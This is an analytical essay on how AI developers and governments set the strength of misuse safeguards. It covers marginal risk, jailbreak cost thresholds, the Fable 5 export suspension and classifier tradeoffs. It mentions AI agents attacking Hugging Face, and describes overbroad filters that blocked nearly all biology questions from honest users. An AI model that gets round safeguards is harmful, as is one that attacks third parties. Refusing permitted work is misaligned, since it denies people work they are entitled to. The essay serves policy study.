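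OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that explains how the company meets its legal duties, uses a still earlier baseline. A model reaches the second of the framework's three tiers for weapons risk if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than they would get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI uses this baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, not how strong its safeguards must be.

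The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with high-risk abilities and no comparable protection (April 2025 version). OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", with information to support that claim.

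Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI emphasised the conditions when it announced the policy. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), so the clause may change.

The conditions are weaker than they look. If a rival already offers the same help with almost no protection, weakening another model's safeguards adds little to the overall risk, so the condition about risk is easy to meet. The main remaining limit is the duty to stay ahead of the rival. If the rival's safeguards cost $500 to defeat, OpenAI could meet that duty with safeguards that cost $600 to defeat, even if it had previously required $40,000. The clause does keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, and two companies that both followed it could not take turns undercutting each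 other. But both could lower their safeguards almost to the level of a third company's.

Rivals can also affect how OpenAI judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. Under the framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group should consider the existing risk from other developers' models and any public evidence of how those developers protect them. The passage doesn't repeat the duty to announce that a rival's behaviour has influenced the decision.

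### When every developer points to the others

The strongest objection to marginal risk is that each developer can use the others' carelessness to excuse its own. Suppose the earlier attacker, who values the harm at $50,000 and has no affordable route without AI, can choose between equally useful models from two companies, X and Y. With either model, the project costs $20,000 plus the cost of defeating the safeguards. Each company can use weak safeguards that cost $500 to defeat or strong ones that cost $35,000.

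| | Y has weak safeguards | Y has strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| X has weak safeguards | Attack, at a cost of $20,500 | Attack using X's model, at a cost of $20,500 |
| X has strong safeguards | Attack using Y's model, at a cost of $20,500 | No attack, since the cheapest route costs $55,000 |

If companies X and Y both have weak safeguards, X can correctly say that strengthening its own would not prevent the attack, because the attacker would use Y's model. Y can say the same about X. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, although their models together make the attack possible.

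The table also shows that marginal reasoning can favour strong safeguards. If Y's safeguards are strong, X's weak ones are the only reason the attack happens, so X's marginal risk is the entire harm. Marginal reasoning therefore supports whatever level the other company has already chosen. With only two companies, an agreement could move both to strong safeguards, and neither could then claim that weakening its own would be harmless. If there were ten companies, any one that refused to agree would give the other nine an excuse to keep their safeguards weak.

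Comparing each model with the latest tools can also hide a large increase in risk over time. Suppose an attacker's project takes 240 days with the tools of 2023, and each new model that comes out shortens it by another ten days. After 18 releases, the project takes 60 days. Each developer could have called its model's ten-day contribution small, but together the models save the attacker 180 days.

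The displacement evidence also raises a practical objection to marginal-risk calculations, which often assume that attackers will use an available alternative. If only half the people one developer blocks would find and use a rival's model, weakening the safeguards gives the other half help they would not otherwise have had. A developer who cites a rival's model to justify weaker safeguards should therefore have to show that the attackers in question would switch to it and do as well with it.

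### Fixed baselines and common minimums

A fixed baseline solves the problem of gradual increases, since the tools of 2021 or 2023 don't improve as new models come out. If worded like Anthropic's, it also prevents companies from citing one another. But over time it matches the tools attackers actually have less and less. A developer may end up blocking help that anyone can get from a model on a home computer, which hurts honest users somewhat and does little to stop determined attackers.

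Even then, the safeguards may do some good, though the case for them is weaker. People who act on impulse may not look for another model, and a developer that monitors a popular service can report someone who would have gone unnoticed running a model at home. A fixed baseline seems right for deciding whether a model is dangerous, while current alternatives are useful for deciding where more protection would prevent the most harm. Knowledge in libraries can reasonably lower the requirement, because no AI developer put it there or can remove it, but a rival's poorly guarded hosted model should not, because the rival can still fix it.

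Once an open-weight model is public, it is more like the library. Nobody can recall it, and developers of closed models gain little by ignoring it. Whoever released it is still responsible for the risk it creates. Otherwise, its developer could use jailbreaks of closed models as an excuse to release it, and the developers of those closed models could then cite the open model when they weakened their own safeguards.

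Common minimum standards deal with the least careful company directly. Timm and colleagues propose one that requires developers to adopt publicly described defences that several leading companies already use. The defences must withstand known or easily found versions of common attacks in weapons-related subjects and cybersecurity. Meeting the standard doesn't guarantee that a model is secure, and Timm and colleagues expect to raise it as attacks improve. But it would remove an attacker's easiest hosted option. In the table above, moving one company from weak to strong safeguards prevents the attack only if the other is already strong, so a rule that covers every company can prevent attacks that no company could prevent alone.

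Such a rule would also make caution less of a commercial disadvantage. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The company said that pausing its own training that September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and argued that shared standards would let developers be cautious without losing ground. The proposal concerns how powerful models should become, not how well developers guard them, but a company faces the same difficulty if it blocks legitimate requests and its rivals don't.

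OpenAI had already called for international standards in its September 2026 post *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the post calls for "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", and the company wants the discussions to cover open models as well as closed ones.

Open models are the hardest to cover, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. A minimum based on filters and account bans would either exempt these models or amount to a ban on releasing the most capable ones. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing leading models' cyber risks doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web. If that continues, raising the minimum for hosted models will still stop attackers who can't or won't use an open one, but it will stop the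 rest only until open models reach the same capability.

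## What level do developers and governments treat as enough?

A common minimum has to specify how hard safeguards must be to defeat. Developers and governments have written several standards for this, but they mostly describe the attacker and the obstacle in words, and none sets a minimum number of hours or dollars.

### Anthropic's reading of its own rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced the policy's 2026 rewrite, explains that the early versions consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. One such level covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic couldn't rule out that a model had reached this level, the company had to make itself "robust to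 persistent attempts" to misuse that ability.

In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic explained how it interpreted those words. It gave no number because it thought nobody could support one. Nobody had yet produced evidence that AI would help someone build and use such a weapon, and there were no solid statistics for calculating the chance of a catastrophe or the expected damage. Anthropic therefore read the rule as requiring it to identify the most likely ways AI could help an individual get and use such a weapon, and to put "significant obstacles" in the way of each.

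Anthropic cites the rule's history to support this reading. When the company wrote the rule, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. It says it aimed to end that situation, which was by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse.

The report describes two stricter readings of the policy, both of which Anthropic rejected. The first would require Anthropic to guard against every path to harm, however unlikely, and the second would require its safeguards to stop every attempt along the paths it had identified. But the policy required Anthropic to watch for jailbreaks and repair them quickly, which would make little sense if no defence was ever allowed to fail. It also called for "proportional" measures, and Anthropic thought that either reading would force it into restrictions whose burdens would far outweigh their benefits.

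These are good reasons not to demand perfection, but companies can still set a numerical standard. A company can admit that somebody will eventually get through and also promise that an expert will need at least 100 hours to do it. Testers can measure those hours directly, so the promise doesn't depend on statistics about weapons attacks. Without such statistics, though, nobody can prove that 100 hours is the right figure.

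Without a minimum standard, it is hard to say what would count as failure. Anthropic came closest to a testable limit when it forecast that effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10–20% of days. But it did not commit to that limit, and promised only that it would very likely notice a much higher rate and consider costly remedies.

The rule was more specific about evidence. Red-team tests had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe beyond what other available tools allowed. Anthropic also had to state in advance what evidence would show that the risk was still within the accepted range.

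Besides the human trials, Anthropic ran automated tests of its classifiers' coverage. They blocked every question from an internal trial about planning an attack, and 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. They blocked less of two outside tests, 64.6% of one on weapons-related knowledge and 72.3% of one on virology. Anthropic hadn't aimed for 100% on these because the tests' creators had left out the most dangerous questions. The results are good evidence of which subjects the classifiers cover, but weak evidence of whether they would stop someone who invents a new jailbreak.

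### Novices and well-resourced teams

Anthropic changed its commitments when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The version that took effect on 8 July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because the world might be less safe if a careful developer paused while others went ahead.

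The policy treats known and novel weapons separately. For known weapons, it covers attackers with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic plans to keep its protections at least as strong as those of 2025, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stealing its weights. That will probably require a strong case that jailbreaks can't easily defeat the safeguards "reliably, sustainably". Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

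The word "sustainably" makes the standard easier to meet than a ban on all jailbreaks, because developers can make up for occasional expert jailbreaks by fixing them quickly. The standard protects less well against anyone who needs only a day or two of help.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of leading universities, and a harm at least as bad as COVID-19. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May to match the threat better. The recommended standard is higher for more capable attackers, so even this team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks this would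 probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels.

Anthropic's own plan for novel weapons doesn't go as far as its recommendation to the industry. The company would cover a wider range of uses with protections at least as strong as those for known weapons, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendation for known weapons, but it states no such expectation for novel ones. At the earlier rate of $520 an hour, a million dollars would pay for more than 1,900 hours of expert jailbreaking. Safeguards that stop a novice with $30,000 could therefore be far too weak to stop the team the policy describes.

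A third threshold covers models that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The recommended standard for these models extends to users backed by leading states. Anthropic's plan also includes a target for its own red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined, which outsiders could in principle check. Meeting this target would make the company's tests more trustworthy, but the target doesn't specify how well the safeguards must perform in them.

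Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's safeguards are adequate, and the company publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. Most models don't require an outside review. The company must obtain one only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves out important information, or if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one.

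### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help creating known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to the right equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

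In cybersecurity, a model rated High can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. A model rated Critical can, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model rated High before releasing it. For one rated Critical, the framework required the company to halt development until it had specified which safeguards would be strong enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" and calls the High standard "super vague".

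The Critical rule became relevant in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber abilities in its next model. OpenAI said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it released Astra with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger. The 2025 framework had left the Critical standard to be written later, so outsiders could not have used the framework to check in advance what Astra's safeguards had to achieve.

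Besides strengthening its filters, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to the small group of testers mentioned earlier. In August, OpenAI had argued that such models should help defenders find and deal with flaws before attackers do. The policy also has a commercial side, since OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

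*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, with strong safeguards, went to the public. This restriction still depends on how hard Fable 5 is to jailbreak. Because the versions share a model, a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards could give an attacker much of the cyber capability Anthropic reserves for its partners.

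Google DeepMind and Meta also tie safeguards to levels of ability. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind bases its threshold for weapons of mass destruction on whether a model could help attackers with low to medium resources. Before general release of such a model, the company must make a safety case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a specific catastrophe. If a model would help significantly but not enough to enable the catastrophe, Meta would withhold it until safeguards reduced the risk to a moderate level. Like OpenAI's "sufficiently", the terms "acceptable" and "moderate" do not specify how much protection is enough.

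### What governments ask for

The AI Security Institute recommends a five-step process. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, preferably naming the attackers it considered and its assumptions about them. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, and plans how to reassess them regularly. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough to meet the requirements it set. The institute wants outsiders to gather or assess some of the evidence, and it sees value in developers publishing their final justification with sensitive parts removed.

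The first step shows why a standard has to specify the kind of attacker. In the institute's example, a developer turns a rule against malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that its safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks. Taken literally, this requirement demands perfection, and no system the institute has tested would meet it. If the requirement covers only a novice with $30,000 and a month to spend, a red team can test whether the developer has met it.

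Under this process, the developer chooses the level. A company could choose a low one, explain it clearly, test its safeguards against it well and still follow all five steps. But it would have to defend that choice to anyone who read the justification, which is harder than defending a promise to "minimize" risk.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a second draft of its guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary and likewise leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define tiers of risk in advance, justify the remaining risk as acceptable, and allow a margin of safety. Their safeguards must also withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, but the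 code doesn't specify how many hours of attack they must withstand.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can also intervene without having published a standard. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government placed both under export controls. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals, even those inside the United States, from using the models. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

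According to Anthropic, a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards prompted the order. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic disputes that the safeguard failure was serious. It found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

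Anthropic's defence depends on distinguishing minor jailbreaks from more serious ones. It sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that they miss fewer harmful ones. A minor jailbreak gets help only with requests in that margin or, sometimes, with ambiguous ones. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets help with one specific dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak is more serious still. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic classed every jailbreak reported by then as minor.

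This account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play the incident down. If its comparison with other models is correct, the Amazon method gave attackers very little they couldn't already get. Anthropic adds that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. By this account, one successful bypass was enough to take a model off the market for nearly three weeks, even though government testers considered its safeguards strong.

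Anthropic blames the lack of an agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak is, and in response is developing a draft scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Besides rating how easily an attacker can obtain and apply a jailbreak, the scale rates how far the jailbreak takes the attacker beyond existing tools, and how many kinds of attack it works for. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon method would score low on the first of these. The companies could use the scale to decide which jailbreak to repair first, and governments could use it to decide when to act.

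### A minimum that outsiders can test

FAR.AI's minimal standard is not meant to define an adequate level of protection. It requires only resistance to common attacks that are known or easy to find. Timm and colleagues write that the right level is hard to define because attackers vary and look for the weakest point, and that defining it fully would require detailed modelling of the risk.

A failure is more informative than a pass. It means the developer has left a weakness that competitors already know how to fix, while a model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to its responses, because the standard leaves those out.

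An outside group can apply the standard without the developer's cooperation, so the developer can't pass by interpreting its own rule generously. The comparison below shows how much the other standards leave to the developer's judgement.

| Standard | Attacker named | How hard misuse must be | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | People with basic scientific training | Significant obstacles on the likeliest paths | Red-team tests, monitoring and proof of quick repairs |
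| Anthropic, 2026, known weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams | Jailbreaks are difficult to use reliably and sustainably | A strong argument |
| Anthropic, 2026, novel weapons (recommended to the industry) | Well-resourced teams | Even they are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably | A strong argument, to a higher standard |
| OpenAI, High level | Novices, for biological and chemical weapons | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently" minimised | An assessment that an internal group reviews |
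| AI Security Institute | The developer decides | The developer decides | Tests, outside assessment and regular review |
| Timm and colleagues | Anyone using common, accessible methods | Those methods do not work reliably | Tests that outsiders can run |

### The price of a higher bar

Fable 5's biology safeguards show how much a strict filter can limit a model's usefulness. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities unavailable elsewhere, and was worried about state weapons programmes as well as individuals. When the classifier blocked a question, a less capable model answered instead, so most users got a weaker answer rather than none.

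On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier that diverted about 85% fewer biology questions in its tests. Anthropic had therefore come to judge that most of the questions it had been blocking were safe to answer, including questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. The change came 59 days after the launch, although Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks of that time.

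Professional researchers gained much less. The model still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic admits that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Many of these researchers want to prevent the same diseases that the safeguards are meant to stop attackers from using. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against.

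Anthropic accepted these drawbacks because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access to the model by weeks or months. The broad filter inconvenienced people with biology questions but let everyone else use the model sooner. Whether that was the better choice depends on how many of the diverted questions needed the stronger model, which the 85% figure doesn't measure.

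Cybersecurity has a similar tradeoff. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version's safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests. Part of that reduction comes from a new policy that lets users look for flaws in software but not develop ways to exploit them. Most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do was find flaws. A developer can therefore wrongly block fewer requests by building a better classifier or by deciding that fewer requests are dangerous, but only the first keeps the level of protection the same.

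Strict safeguards also made it harder for outsiders to study the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because every user had to let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Keeping these records helps a developer find misuse after it happens, but it somewhat reduces honest users' privacy.

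Computing is a smaller expense, and it has fallen. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers required 23.7% more computing and increased refused requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to its paper. On a service that handles a million requests a day, that would mean 3,800 more refusals daily, nearly all of them to people with no bad intentions. Anthropic's later system needed only about 1% more computing, because it runs a light check on every exchange and a more intensive one only on suspicious cases. The people who build safeguards are scarcer than computing time. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

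OpenAI mainly lost time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the evidence about Astra, together with its agents' attack on Hugging Face, made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards throughout training. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after saying that Astra might have critical abilities. Some of that time would have passed anyway, and OpenAI never announced an original release date from which to measure the delay. Two days before the launch, OpenAI was still declining to give a release date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

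### Would a number help?

Critics who find the companies' standards vague want to know what result would make a developer withhold a model. One possible answer is the limit on expected harm in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. Anthropic replied in 2025 that nobody could estimate such a risk with confidence. In its 2026 policy, the company similarly says it can't yet describe in advance, in highly specific detail, which safeguards will be needed.

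Anthropic concedes that this flexibility is a problem because developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are adequate. That would remove the conflict of interest, but the third parties would still need some way to decide.

The developers' objection is much stronger against a limit on risk than against a limit on effort. Estimates of how many people will attempt an attack may be uncertain by a factor of 100, so one honest expert could place a model far above a limit on expected deaths while another places it far below. The time a red team needs to defeat the safeguards is far easier to observe.

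An effort threshold would still have to define the test precisely. The figure for Anthropic's public challenge could be 33 hours, 50 hours or nearly 900, depending on whose time counted, so a company that had promised "100 hours" could be judged to have met or missed its target in the same trial. Safe ratings avoid this problem by specifying the testers' tools, what counts as an opening and when the clock runs. An equivalent rule for AI would have to specify the testers' skill, what they are told about the defences, how many questions they must get answered, and whether other people's failed attempts count.

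FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 grows in proportion to the number of failed attacks, so about 2,100 failures instead of 1,000 would raise it to $30,000, the limit of a novice's budget. A regulator could specify such a test, but it would cover only attackers who search at random among the same methods. It would therefore suit a minimum standard better than a claim that safeguards are adequate.

### Defences outside the model

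Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, think efforts to perfect a model's safeguards are largely misdirected. Their March 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, compares making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

They mainly argue that a model lacks the information it would need to recognise misuse. A phishing email may only remind someone about a deadline and ask them to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To make a model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all. Raising the work factor wouldn't help, because the attacker doesn't need a jailbreak.

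Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument about biological weapons. They wrote that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions an attacker would ask during these steps concern ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of giving no help.

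They would therefore put most defences at the points where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites, for example, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They would have red teams give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than ask whether somebody can misuse a model, because the answer to that question is always yes.

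The essay makes an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, which it says models should refuse to produce. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that monitoring users is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each alone. They say the threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter attackers. Much of what developers now do around their models is monitoring and enforcement of this kind, so the disagreement is narrower than the essay's title suggests.

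A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of these points but objects to the general rule. It argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that developers have to decide which is best in each case. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes the same disagreement. Supporters of safeguards in the model say that developers can deal with some harmful outputs most efficiently at the source, while critics say that such limits hold back useful applications and prevent little harm. The paper calls many of the critics' arguments compelling but doesn't try to settle the debate.

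Fable 5 provides a test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that wasn't available in 2024. At launch, Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology, which was almost exactly what they had said a developer would have to do. The burden on honest users was as large as they had predicted. But the narrower classifier then let most everyday questions through and, according to Anthropic, still generally blocked the dangerous and ambiguous ones. Context mattered less for questions about symptoms than for professional research, where the same request can come from a vaccine laboratory or an attacker.

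For those cases, Anthropic is trying to supply the missing context by checking who is asking. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. Anthropic thereby accepts that a question's content is sometimes not enough to judge it by, but it keeps control of the model. The program leaves out researchers who can't get approval.

The claim that dangerous information is already online has held up less well. It may still hold for textbook knowledge, but Anthropic now says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment helps with one of the practical steps that Narayanan and Kapoor identified as the real obstacle. That also makes defences outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, more valuable, because they work even when an attacker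 has a jailbreak or an open-weight model.

Such defences also cost money, most of which comes from people who had no part in building the model. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and think that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost because they profit from the beneficial uses, but that no existing legal tool can make them pay.
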